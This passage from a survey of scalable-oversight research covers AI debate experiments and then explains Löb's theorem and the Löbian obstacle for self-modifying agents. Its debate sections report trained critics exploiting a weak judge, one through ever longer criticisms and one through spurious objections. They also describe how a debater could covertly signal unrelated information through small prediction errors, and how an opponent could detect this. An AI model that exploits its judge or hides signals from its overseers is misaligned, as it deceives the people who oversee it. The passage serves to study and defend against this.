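With the judge alone, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, although its rewards kept rising. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the judge-only peak. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability of the accuracy more important than the extra two points, because developers without correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

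The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long ones. Limits of up to 150 words solved this but prevented the critic from explaining complicated objections. The researchers think that players trained with debate will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them somehow.

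A similar experiment by Wells and others (2026) had an apparently conflicting result. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy rose in that experiment, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. They attribute the difference partly to its easier problems, most of which the model could solve from the start. But Kenton and colleagues' own critic also exploited the judge until they limited how much it could write, so the different results may have less to do with debate itself than with how well the researchers balanced the game.

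The studies also differ on rebuttals. Kenton and colleagues found that a weaker judge was exploited sooner, but that letting the solver rebut the critic made up for this. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, but their models weren't learning from the verdicts. Rebuttals may matter more when the critic is learning to mislead the judge.

### People and models as judges

Most of these experiments used a weak model in place of a human judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model judges, with 507 people across five experiments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one. Judges chose between the statements before and after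 reading the debate. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the general topic.

Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing a single adviser, who might be arguing for either statement, did not help (51.3% to 48.8%). Results for models were mixed. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance.

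The paper's title claims slightly more than these figures support. The models began with far more correct answers than the people did, so they had less room to improve and could more easily get worse. A score of 57.6% is still poor on a question with two possible answers. People did better with a weighted vote among several judges, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no form of group judgement significantly helped the models.

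The topics may also explain why models benefited less here than in some of Elasky and colleagues' tests. A judge can check a claim that an input breaks a program by working through that input, but can't check what happened to supersonic aircraft using only a transcript.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the two models cooperate. When they disagree, they look for the point on which their disagreement depends, and either may adopt the other's answer. A weaker judge then sees the result. On very hard exam questions, judges chose correctly 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate, in which the models had to defend their original answers.

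Cooperation has an advantage when both models are trying to find the truth, because the one that was wrong can admit it. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are broadly honest and reason reliably. They also show that if the models usually agree, accuracy depends mostly on the models and very little on the judge. The judge is then trusting the pair more than checking them. But two copies of one model may share a mistake, and two dishonest models could agree on a lie. Debate at least gives each model a reason to expose the other, so cooperation's better score doesn't show that it is safer with untrusted models.

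### Winning honestly with another aim

All these methods try to ensure that the judge reaches the right verdict. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (September 2026), Holland, Zhu and Xue argued that a debater still has a lot of freedom, because there are usually many true arguments that would win and it can choose among them for its own reasons. In a debate about whether a bridge is safe, for instance, it could give only true reasons but pick the ones that make a particular supplier look good. The judge would be right about the bridge but might come away with a skewed opinion of the supplier.

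Holland and colleagues show how this could happen in the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice predicts the raters' votes. The judge has to allow small errors in her predictions, because a sample of raters gives only an estimate. Alice can use this allowance to signal whether a claim unrelated to the question is true, by making her predictions slightly too high if it is true and slightly too low if it is false. The information revealed in each round is proportional to the square of the shift, so a small shift reveals very little. Over many rounds the total can be substantial, while Alice remains almost as likely to win.

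They propose that the opposing debater look at Alice's errors over several rounds together. Errors that are acceptable in a single round will stand out if they keep going in the same direction. This gives the verifier more work and limits only this way of sending a signal. It would not catch the debater in the bridge example, because all of that debater's statements are accurate.

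## Why a formal system cannot vouch for its equal or its superior

Debates, interactive proofs and proof checkers all deal with one claim at a time. Anyone who plans to rely on a stronger reasoner for years would rather prove once that everything it concludes is true. If both parties reason by formal proof, mathematical logic limits when one can prove this about the other. A theory can sometimes prove that everything a weaker theory proves is true, but it can't prove this about itself or about a theory that proves everything it does and more.

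### Turning proofs into numbers

The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA). By its principle of induction, if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA has one such axiom for every property its language can express. That makes infinitely many axioms, but a program can easily tell whether a given sentence is one of them, so it can check any proof in PA.

PA is about numbers, not proofs. In 1931, however, Kurt Gödel showed how to translate statements about proofs into statements about numbers. We give every formula a code number, much as a computer stores text as numbers, and do the same for every sequence of formulas. Checking a proof then becomes a calculation. "T proves A" means that some number is the code of a valid proof of A from the axioms of T, which is a statement that arithmetic can express. Logicians write it as

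□A.

When there are two theories, □ₜA means that T proves A, and □ₛA means that S does.

Since an inconsistent theory proves every statement, T is consistent as long as it doesn't prove 0 = 1. Soundness is a larger claim, that everything T proves is true. T can't express this in a single sentence, because arithmetic has no formula that picks out exactly its own true sentences, as Alfred Tarski showed. The nearest substitute is the *soundness schema*, a list with one entry for every formula A:

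□A → A.

The entry for a sentence A reads "if T proves A, then A". If A is about an unspecified number n, the entry covers every value of n. When A is 0 = 1, the entry reads "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 isn't 1, this means that T doesn't prove 0 = 1, which is the same as T being consistent.

People who use Peano arithmetic (PA) to find out what is true act as if, for every statement S, S is true whenever PA proves it. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if PA is consistent, it can't prove this for the statement 0 = 1. The gap is not small, because PA also can't prove it for some of the statements people care about.

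### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb's theorem, published in 1955, rules this out:

If T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

So a theory can prove an entry only when it can also prove A itself, and in that case the entry is unnecessary. Löb was answering a question Leon Henkin asked in 1952 about sentences that assert their own provability. Löb's theorem implies that all such sentences are provable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Löb credited the general theorem to an anonymous referee, who turned out to be Henkin.

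The proof, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* sets out, uses three facts about □:

- (a) If T proves A, then T proves □A. T contains enough arithmetic to carry out the calculation that checks the proof.
- (b) T proves □(A → C) → (□A → □C). A proof of "if A, then C" and a proof of A together make a proof of C.
- (c) T proves □A → □□A. This is fact (a) again, but this time T itself proves it.

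It also uses a sentence B for which T proves

B ↔ (□B → A).

B is therefore equivalent to "if T proves B, then A". Gödel's method for constructing self-referential sentences produces such a B for any A. B resembles the paradoxical sentence "If this sentence is true, then the moon is made of cheese", with provability in place of truth.

Now assume that T proves □A → A. Then T proves each of these lines:

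1. B → (□B → A). This is half of the equivalence above.
2. □(B → (□B → A)). T proves line 1, so by (a) it proves that line 1 has a proof.
3. □B → □(□B → A). This comes from line 2 by (b).
4. □B → (□□B → □A). This comes from line 3 by (b).
5. □B → □□B. This is (c).
6. □B → □A. This combines lines 4 and 5.
7. □B → A. This combines line 6 with the assumption that □A → A.
8. B. Line 7 is the other side of the equivalence, so B follows.
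9. □B. T has now proved B, so (a) applies.
10. A. This follows from lines 7 and 9.

The first six lines hold for any A, true or false. The proof first uses the assumption at line 7, and by line 10 T has proved A. So if A is false, a theory that proves "if A is provable, then A is true" also proves a falsehood. Taking A to be 0 = 1 gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because a theory that proves its own consistency then proves 0 = 1.

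A real machine can search only for proofs up to some length. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, so limiting the search doesn't by itself remove the difficulty.

The ten lines also rely on nothing about numbers except the three facts and the existence of B. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief, which satisfy the same three conditions, become inconsistent once they can express sentences like B. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these logics. The argument may not apply to real people, because they don't satisfy the conditions. One condition requires that someone who believes something always believes that they believe it.

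### From one theory to another

Löb's theorem is about a theory's statements about itself, but it quickly gives a result about two theories. Let T contain arithmetic, and let S prove everything that T proves. Then T can prove "if S proves A, then A" only when T already proves A:

1. Suppose T proves □ₛA → A.
2. S proves everything T proves, so S also proves □ₛA → A.
3. By Löb's theorem for S, S proves A.
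4. A program can check S's proof of A, and T can carry out that check as a calculation, so T proves □ₛA.
5. From steps 1 and 4, T proves A.

If A is 0 = 1, the supposition in step 1 is that T proves S consistent, and the conclusion is that T proves 0 = 1. A consistent T therefore can't prove S consistent, let alone sound. This holds whether S is stronger than T or is T itself. It also holds for a reasoner that uses T's axioms on a faster computer, because speed makes no difference to the argument.

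A theory can prove that a weaker theory is consistent, as ZFC does for PA. But this will not reassure anyone who seriously doubts PA, because ZFC assumes far more.

### A parent that acts only on proofs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied these results to AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group Yudkowsky co-founded. Patrick LaVictoire, quoted in MIRI's *New report* (2015), explains that the group's researchers often cite Löb's theorem, from 1955, because it illustrates the self-reference that arises when an algorithm has to treat its own output as part of the world it reasons about.

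An agent that rewrites itself many times has a reason to seek proof that each rewrite is safe, not just a high probability. If each of a million rewrites had an independent one-in-a-million chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance of at least one fault would be about 63%.

For example, suppose a program controls a dam's gates, and its goal is to keep the water below the top of the dam.

1. The program, which we can call the parent, reasons in a theory T. It takes an action only after proving in T that the action meets the goal.
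2. One possible action is to hand the dam over to a successor. The successor follows the same rule, but its proofs are in a theory S. It may search much faster than the parent and find plans that the parent would have missed.
3. By its own rule, the parent must first prove that handing over meets the goal. It inspects the successor's code and proves that the successor never acts without a proof. So for every action b, the parent can prove:

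   successor does b → □ₛ(b meets the goal).

4. What it needs to prove, for every b, is:

   successor does b → b meets the goal.

The difference is the step from "S proves that b meets the goal" to "b meets the goal", which is an instance of the soundness schema for S. If S is at least as strong as T, T can prove this instance only for actions that T already proves to meet the goal. The parent would have to find its own proof for each action the successor might take, and a parent that could do this would have little need for a successor.

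Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle. It applies even if the successor is an exact copy of the parent. It also applies to the parent's own later decisions, if the parent has to approve them before knowing what they will be. The obstacle differs from Rice's theorem, which concerns the difficulty of working out what an arbitrary program will do. Here the parent can have a complete and correct proof of how the successor decides and still be unable to conclude that its decisions are good.

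### Successors that get weaker

The parent can approve a successor whose theory is weak enough. Let T+1 be the theory T with every instance of the soundness schema for T ("if T proves φ, then φ") added as an axiom. If T is sound, the new axioms are all true, so T+1 is sound too. A parent that reasons in T+1 can take the missing step from "T proves φ" to φ for a successor that reasons in T, because the instances it needs are axioms.

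Adding the schema for T+1 gives T+2, and adding the schema for T+2 gives T+3. A parent in T+3 can approve a successor in T+2, which can approve one in T+1, which can approve one in T, so the theory gets weaker at every handover. A theory with its *own* soundness schema among its axioms would not solve this, because by Löb's theorem it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

The mathematical ability lost at each step is real, as Goodstein sequences show. To make one, we write a number in base 2, and any exponent at least as large as the base is also written in that base. We then change every 2 into a 3 and subtract 1. Next we write the result in base 3 in the same way, change every 3 into a 4, subtract 1, and so on. If we start with 4, which is 2², the next number is 3³ − 1, or 26. In base 3 that is 2 × 3² + 2 × 3 + 2, so the next is 2 × 4² + 2 × 4 + 2 − 1, or 41. The sequence continues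 with 60, 83 and 109, and seems to grow for ever.

In fact it reaches 0, although the number of steps has more than 121 million digits. The reason becomes clearer if we write each number after the first in its own base:

| Number | Base | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 3 | 2 2 2 |
| 41 | 4 | 2 2 1 |
| 60 | 5 | 2 2 0 |
| 83 | 6 | 2 1 5 |
| 109 | 7 | 2 1 4 |

Raising the base makes the number bigger without changing its digits, while subtracting 1 lowers a digit. A digit can go back up only when one to its left goes down, as in the step from 2 2 0 to 2 1 5. Eventually the digits on the left all reach 0.

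Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence ends at 0, whatever number it starts with. For larger starting numbers the exponents grow as well, so the proof replaces the rows of digits with *ordinals*, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. Ordinals can get smaller, but not for ever. (Goodstein's sequences were more general than the ones above. *Mathematical Incompleteness Results in First-Order Peano Arithmetic* (2021) notes that most accounts describe the later version of Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris.)

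For each particular starting number, PA can prove that the Goodstein sequence ends, but Kirby and Paris showed in 1982 that it can't prove this for *every* starting number at once. *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024) states that, in PA, the claim that a very broad class of Goodstein sequences all end is equivalent to the claim that PA is *1-consistent*. PA is 1-consistent if it never proves a false statement of the form "some number has property P", where P is a property that a program can check for any given number. Since PA+1 has the whole soundness schema for PA, it proves that PA is 1-consistent, and therefore that the sequences end. Adding only the statement that PA is consistent would not be enough to prove this.

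A program can take any number and follow its Goodstein sequence until it reaches 0. A parent that reasons in PA+1 can prove that this program always finishes, but the successor it can approve reasons in PA and can't prove this.

Starting with a stronger theory only postpones the problem. If the parent uses T+1000, its descendants are back at T after a thousand handovers. Logicians can also combine T+1, T+2, T+3 and so on into a single theory, T+ω, where ω is the first infinite ordinal. A parent in T+ω can approve a successor in T+n for any n, but it has to choose a particular n, which leaves only n more handovers before its descendants reach T. Each handover lowers the ordinal that labels the theory, and a decreasing sequence of ordinals must be finite, so the chain must end for the same reason that Goodstein sequences do.

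A proof that uses ordinals also shows why the result about S and T needs S to prove *everything* that T proves. *Goodstein revisited* (2014) describes how Gerhard Gentzen proved that PA is consistent. He assigned an ordinal to every proof in PA and showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. Repeating this would produce an endless descending sequence of ordinals, which is impossible, so PA has no proof of a contradiction. PA can't prove that such a sequence is impossible, but the rest of the argument needs very little arithmetic. The argument therefore fits into a theory that proves some things PA can't, including PA's consistency, but doesn't prove everything PA does.

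### Weaver's machine and its assistant

The parent has to judge decisions that a successor hasn't made yet. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013), which takes most of its cases from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, describes a machine that gets stuck even when the proof already exists. The machine reasons in a theory S and is allowed to perform a certain action once it has established a statement A.

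To save time, the machine builds an assistant that searches for proofs in the machine's own theory, S. The assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine can prove that the assistant works correctly, so it can conclude that S proves A, but it can't conclude A from that. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it can already prove that the check will succeed.

The machine can also get stuck without an assistant. It might find a short proof that A is provable, perhaps by describing a procedure that would print a proof of A, when that proof is too long for any computer to write out. The machine then has no proof of A itself, so it is not allowed to act.

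The designer can easily fix these two cases by letting the machine act on "S proves A" whenever it may act on A. This builds the designer's confidence that S is sound into the machine's rules for acting, without letting its theory prove anything new.

The remedy fails when the condition for acting is a statement about every number, "for every n, A(n)". The machine may be able to prove "for every n, S proves A(n)" and yet be unable to prove either "for every n, A(n)" or that S proves it. Weaver's example takes A(n) to be "n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in S". If n is not such a code, S can prove this by calculation. If n is such a code, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). The machine can follow this argument, so it can prove that S proves A(n) for every n. But "for every n, A(n)" means that S is consistent, which S can't prove unless it is inconsistent. Every consistent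 theory of this kind has the same gap.

The parent at the dam has a problem of this form. It can prove that, for every action the successor takes, S proves that the action meets the goal. The easy remedy would let the parent act on a proof that handing over provably meets the goal, but the parent doesn't have such a proof.

In Weaver's last case, the machine proves "either A is true or S proves A". It could act if it established the first half, and the easy remedy would let it act if it established the second, but it can't establish which half holds. Adding permissions for "S proves that S proves A" and so on doesn't help. Weaver's own solution, a new logical notion of when one is entitled to assert a statement, is one of several technical ways around the obstacle.

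### Building and checking without blanket trust

Löb's theorem doesn't stop anyone from building a successor. AI companies today build new models without any proof that the models' conclusions will be true. The parent at the dam refuses only because its designers forbade it to act without a proof. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say they don't expect the obstacle to block the development of AI. They present it as a puzzle about how a rational agent could coherently approve of changes to itself.

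The parent can also use the successor's work if it checks each proof, as mathematicians do with Lean. But the parent then has to stay involved in every decision, and a proof may take too long to check when a decision is urgent.

Checking works best when the successor is stronger only in computing power, because its proofs then rest on axioms the parent already accepts. Checking helps less when the successor has extra axioms. Suppose the parent reasons in PA, and a successor that reasons in PA+1 gives it a proof that every Goodstein sequence ends. The parent can confirm that each step follows from the axioms of PA+1, but this only establishes that PA+1 proves the statement. To conclude that the statement is true, the parent would have to accept the extra axioms too.

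### The dispute over soundness as a belief

In 2021, the essay *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* started a debate on the internet forum LessWrong over whether the obstacle matters even to an agent that reasons by logic. The essay accepts the mathematics but denies that it has much to do with trust. It argues that every agent has to assume its reasoning fits the world, and that no logic can prove this. For instance, a chess program whose rules leave out castling can follow its logic perfectly and still be wrong about what will happen in a game. People rely on their own reasoning without a proof that it is sound. An agent that reasons in a logic L could likewise hold a belief, outside L, that L is sound, and then accept any proof in L, whoever found it.

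A critic in the comments asked what such an agent would do differently from the parent in the original model. If the belief has no effect on its decisions, the agent gets stuck where the parent did. If the belief does affect its decisions, the agent is reasoning in a stronger logic, L plus "L is sound". That logic is safe if L is sound, but an agent using it can vouch only for agents that reason in L. It still can't vouch for an agent like itself, which uses more than L.

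The author replied that a parent needn't care what else its successor believes, as long as the successor acts only on valid proofs in L. The successor's other beliefs could even be inconsistent. The critic thought this just restated the obstacle, which is that an agent always acts on a stronger logic than the one it can endorse.

The proposal works for a single handover. An agent that believes L is sound can give the dam to a successor that acts only on proofs in L, which is one step down the chain from L+1 to L. That may be enough for a person who wants one machine to find proofs, but it isn't enough if the successor must later approve its own successor on the same terms. The successor would then have to act on the belief that L is sound, and the first agent cannot vouch for decisions based on that belief.

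Both sides agreed that an agent can accept a proof in its own logic once it has the proof. The critic added that an agent can also trust its future self if it can simulate exactly what that self will do. The obstacle arises only with reasoning that the agent can't foresee.

The critic saw one legitimate way out, which is to stop basing an agent's decisions on logic. Some other process, such as one trained by rewards, would decide when to rely on a formal proof, much as people do. This gives up the original aim of describing the whole agent in logic, and it does not explain why the other process deserves trust. More recent work has started from agents that reason with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for such agents, but add that he did not show that they would approve of their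 successors.

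## Ways around the limit within logic

Logicians have proposed several ways for a parent program that acts only on proofs to get around the Löbian obstacle. Some use an unusual series of theories, some change what the parent has to prove, and one relies on a different interpretation of what Gödel's theorem forbids.

### A chain with no last theory

In the chain PA+3, PA+2, PA+1, PA, each theory can vouch for the next, but the chain soon reaches PA. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper describes a chain T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on that never ends, and every theory in it contains PA. It depends on a condition ψ(n), which means that n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice). Tₙ consists of PA and one axiom for every formula φ:

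ψ(n) → (if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ).

PA can check ψ for any particular number, so if ZF is consistent, PA proves ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on. Tₙ therefore proves every instance of the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁, and a parent that reasons in Tₙ can approve a successor that reasons in Tₙ₊₁.

PA can't prove that ψ holds for *every* number, because that would mean proving ZF consistent. The construction relies on this. If T₀ could assume ψ for every number, it could prove that each theory in the chain asserts that the next is sound, and a contradiction would follow by an argument like Löb's. So T₀ proves that ψ fails for some number, i.e. that ZF is inconsistent, which hardly any mathematician believes.

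If ψ really failed at some number m, the chain would be an ordinary descending chain. The extra axioms of Tₘ would require nothing, so Tₘ would amount to PA, the theory before it to PA+1, and T₀ to PA+m. T₀ proves that such an m exists, but for each number we could write down, it also proves that m is not that number.

A false theorem of this kind could do damage. T₀ proves that a program searching for a contradiction in ZF will eventually finish. If the dam's controller had to make sure that a gate eventually opened, it could approve a plan to open the gate when that search ends, and the gate would never open.

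### The procrastination paradox

Replacing ψ with a different condition would not remove the problem. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes the procrastination paradox, in which an agent wants a certain button pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or wait. It reasons that if it waits, its next self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. The button gets pressed in both cases, so the agent concludes that it can wait. Every later self reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

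The reasoning requires only that each agent trusts the next one's proofs. In the endless chain, Tₙ lets each agent do so, and every agent can then prove that the button will get pressed if that agent waits, which is false. Therefore, if each theory in an endless chain implies that everything the next one proves is true, the chain must prove falsehoods.

An agent that reasons in ZFC can't trust its next self's proofs, so it can't justify waiting and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the procrastination paradox, and warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. They note that a system by Christiano and others, which uses probabilities instead of proofs, has the paradox in almost the same form. According to a comment in the forum discussion *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, one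 can build agents that do press the button, but they lack the desired trust in their successors.

Trust is possible for a narrower range of claims. In 2013 Fallenstein constructed an endless chain of theories that prove only true statements. Each theory proves that the next proves only true claims of the form "for every time t, a certain test succeeds", where a program can carry out the test. "The water never goes over the dam" has this form if a program can simulate the dam, but "someone eventually presses the button" does not.

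A false claim of this form has a counterexample that a program can check. If Tₙ₊₁ proved that the water never goes over the dam, but the water did go over at some time t, Tₙ₊₁ could also prove by calculation that it went over at t, and would be inconsistent. So Tₙ only has to prove that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

This is also enough for some goals other than safety. Suppose an agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and later rewards count for less, so that the total is always finite. The agent can then express the claim that a new plan is at least as good as the old one in the required form: for all times t and s, the new plan's reward up to t, plus the most it could earn after t, is at least the old plan's reward up to s.

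### Safe for κ steps

Fallenstein also found a way for every agent in a series to use the same theory, called *parametric polymorphism*. The theory, P, is PA with an extra symbol κ, which stands for a whole number that the axioms never specify. It has one further axiom for every formula φ(κ):

κ > 0 → (if P proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1)).

The parent at the dam now only has to prove that the dam will be safe for κ steps. Its successor follows the same rule one step later, so the parent knows that the successor acts only if P proves that the dam will be safe for κ steps from then. By the axiom, the dam will be safe for κ − 1 steps from then. Adding the parent's own step gives κ steps from now. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. The successor can be an exact copy of the parent, and so can its own successor.

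Löb's theorem doesn't cause trouble here because when P proves a statement, it trusts only a slightly weaker version, with κ reduced by one. If φ is 0 = 1, the axiom means that P is consistent if κ is above 0, so P can't prove that κ is above 0.

We can also see from outside P that it is sound. When κ is 0, the extra axioms require nothing, so they are true and so is everything P proves. It follows that the axioms are true when κ is 1, then when κ is 2, and so on.

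In exchange, the parent gives up any guarantee about the whole future. Someone outside the system can see that the proof works for every κ and conclude that the dam will be safe forever. The parent can't draw that conclusion, or even prove that κ is at least 1. Being unable to prove this keeps the parent from procrastinating. If it has to prove that someone will press the button within κ steps, it must press the button immediately, because it can't rule out that κ is 0.

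### Assertible rather than true

Weaver adds a new notion to arithmetic. A statement is *assertible* if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. The main axioms are:

- If A is true, then A is assertible.
- If A(n) is assertible for every n, then "for every n, A(n)" is assertible.
- If A and "if A, then B" are both assertible, then B is assertible.
- The system's own axioms are assertible.

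The system has no axiom that whatever is assertible is true, and it doesn't assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false.

With these axioms, the system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. Its axioms are assertible, and any statement deduced from assertible statements is also assertible.

With this, Weaver's machine no longer gets stuck in the earlier cases, provided that its designer lets it act on any condition it proves assertible. If it has established that its theory proves A(n) for every n, then each A(n) is assertible, and so is "for every n, A(n)". If it has established that either A is true or its theory proves A, then A is assertible either way. The machine can even prove that its own consistency is assertible.

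It still can't conclude that it is consistent. Adding the missing axiom would produce a contradiction through a sentence L that means "L is not assertible". If L were true, it would be assertible by the first axiom, which contradicts what L means, so L is false. L is therefore assertible, and the missing axiom would make it true as well.

Weaver proves that if the original arithmetic is sound, the system never proves a false statement of arithmetic and never proves that a false one is assertible. This gives the designer a good reason to let the machine act on assertibility, but the designer has to supply that reason because the machine can't prove the result about itself. Handing over to a copy also adds a layer of assertibility. If the successor acts when it has proved that its plan is assertibly good, the parent can conclude only that it is assertible that the plan is assertibly good.

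*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) offers two logics that drop one of the conditions of Löb's proof, the principle that anyone who believes something also believes that they believe it. In one of these logics, an agent believes a statement only if its beliefs don't rule out that it knows the statement to be true. Such an agent can believe that its own beliefs are consistent.

A program that searches for proofs in PA can't make use of this, because provability in PA always satisfies the corresponding principle.

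The logics also have a problem with knowledge that Richard Montague described in 1963. They keep the rules that whatever an agent knows is true and that the agent knows every theorem. These rules lead to a contradiction if the logic can express the sentence "The agent does not know this sentence." If the agent knew it, it would be true, so the agent wouldn't know it. The agent therefore doesn't know it. But this proves the sentence, so it is a theorem and the agent does know it. The argument doesn't use the principle that the paper drops. The logics avoid the contradiction only if they exclude such sentences, and the paper itself argues that a realistic agent must be able to express sentences of this kind.

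### Does PA prove its own consistency after all?

Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, argues that PA proves its own consistency if we understand consistency as David Hilbert did. Gödel's theorem is about a single sentence, "for every x, x is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1". Artemov replaces that sentence with an endless list: 0 is not the code of such a proof, 1 is not the code of such a proof, and so on. A *selector proof* of the list has two parts. The selector is a program that takes any n and produces a proof in PA of the statement about n. The verifier is one ordinary proof in PA that the selector always works.

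A simple case starts with PA and adds the axiom that PA is consistent, then the axiom that the resulting theory is consistent, and so on forever. Any proof in the combined theory uses only finitely many of these axioms, so it belongs to some stage of the construction. The next stage includes the axiom that this stage is consistent, so the selector only has to find the proof's stage and apply that axiom.

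The selector for PA itself is more complicated. PA can't define truth for all its sentences at once, but it can define truth for sentences up to any given level of complexity. The selector takes a proof, finds a definition that covers its most complex formula, and shows that every line is true. Since 0 = 1 is not true, it can't be one of the lines.

Artemov thinks that Gödel's sentence is too strong. The axioms of PA hold in some structures that contain infinitely large numbers besides the ordinary ones, and there "for every x" includes the infinitely large numbers. In some of these structures, an infinitely large number counts as the code of a proof of 0 = 1, although it doesn't correspond to any proof anyone could write down.

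Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, sets out what the method can and can't do:

- PA has a selector proof that every Goodstein sequence ends, although it has no ordinary proof of this.
- PA has selector proofs that some slightly stronger theories are consistent.
- PA has no selector proof that PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent" is consistent. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire had each noticed this in 2019.
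- Selectors that produce selector proofs are no more powerful than ordinary selectors.

The last consistency result follows from a general rule. A theory T has a selector proof of the consistency of a theory W exactly when T can prove "if T is consistent, then W is consistent".

This rule also suggests the strongest objection to Artemov's argument. If W is T itself, T only has to prove "if T is consistent, then T is consistent", which is trivial. There is also a trivial selector, which uses the same reasoning as Weaver's machine. If n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1, the selector writes out the check. Otherwise, it derives the statement from the contradiction. This selector works just as well for an inconsistent theory.

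Artemov's November 2026 restatement, *Provability of Consistency*, excludes that selector. It requires a consistency proof to be a sound mathematical argument first, and uses the version in PA only to confirm that the argument needs no axioms beyond those of PA. Artemov points out that the usual reading of Gödel's theorem also needs an informal judgement, because PA can prove some artificial versions of the consistency sentence and we have to decide that they don't count.

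According to the restatement, Gödel's theorem rules out a selector whose proofs all use the same finite set of PA's axioms. PA can prove that any finite set of its own axioms is sound, so it could turn such a selector proof into an ordinary proof of Gödel's sentence. Artemov's selector avoids this because more complex proofs require more of PA's axioms.

Artemov concludes that logic presents no barrier to AI systems that verify themselves. Gadsby takes no side on whether the list is the right way to express consistency. Even if it is, the list doesn't give the parent at the dam what it needs. Once the parent has a particular proof, it can check without a selector whether the last line is 0 = 1. Its difficulty is with the proofs the successor hasn't found yet. A selector proof shows the parent that PA can prove the right statement about each of them. To conclude that all those statements are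 true, the parent would again need to assume that what PA proves is true.

Gadsby includes an older result that supports the same point. For every number n and every sentence A, PA can prove "if n is the code of a proof of A, then A", and PA can prove that it can do this. A parent can therefore know in advance that it will be able to accept each of its successor's proofs once it sees that proof, but it can't accept them all beforehand.

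### Strength of other kinds

Löb's theorem leaves some kinds of strength untouched.

The theory behind Gentzen's consistency proof, for example, is weaker than PA in one way and stronger in another. It allows induction only for properties a program can check, which is much less than PA allows. But it adds the principle that no program can generate an endless descending sequence of ordinals below ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. PA can prove the corresponding principle for each smaller ordinal, but not for ε₀.

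A parent that reasoned in Gentzen's theory could approve a successor that reasoned in PA, as long as the goal was to pass a checkable test at every time. The successor could prove some things that the parent couldn't. But the parent's designers would have to accept transfinite induction up to ε₀, and someone who doubts PA may doubt that too.

A theory can also add new concepts without adding new theorems of a certain kind. One theory is a *conservative extension* of another for some class of statements if it contains the other theory and proves no further statements in that class. For example, ACA₀ is a theory about numbers and sets of numbers. It contains PA, but PA already proves every statement purely about numbers that ACA₀ proves. Logicians can show this using much less than PA, and Gadsby uses it to get selector proofs in PA from proofs in ACA₀.

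A parent that trusts PA's conclusions about numbers can therefore trust ACA₀'s equally. This can be useful because some of these statements have far shorter proofs in ACA₀ than in PA. The parent still needs a reason to trust PA. If it reasons in PA, it can prove only that the successor's conclusions about numbers have proofs in PA.

Proof checkers can gain speed in much the same way. Jared Davis's Milawa, a theorem prover from 2009, starts with a small checker that accepts only very elementary steps. The user then writes a faster checker that can take larger steps. The small checker verifies a proof that every statement the faster one accepts also has a proof in elementary steps. Milawa can then switch to the faster checker and use it to approve an even faster one.

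Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the small checker never has to prove that its own theorems are true. It only has to prove that, given enough time, it could accept everything the new checker accepts. The user already trusted proofs made of elementary steps, and can now trust the same conclusions without writing those proofs out. The gain is entirely in speed, since every checker in the series can prove the same theorems.

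Users of provers based on higher-order logic (HOL), which also allows statements about properties and functions, can apply the same method to a single task. They define a procedure inside the logic, such as a test for whether a number is prime, and prove once that its answers are always correct. They can then run the procedure on each number instead of constructing a long proof. Logicians call this a form of reflection.

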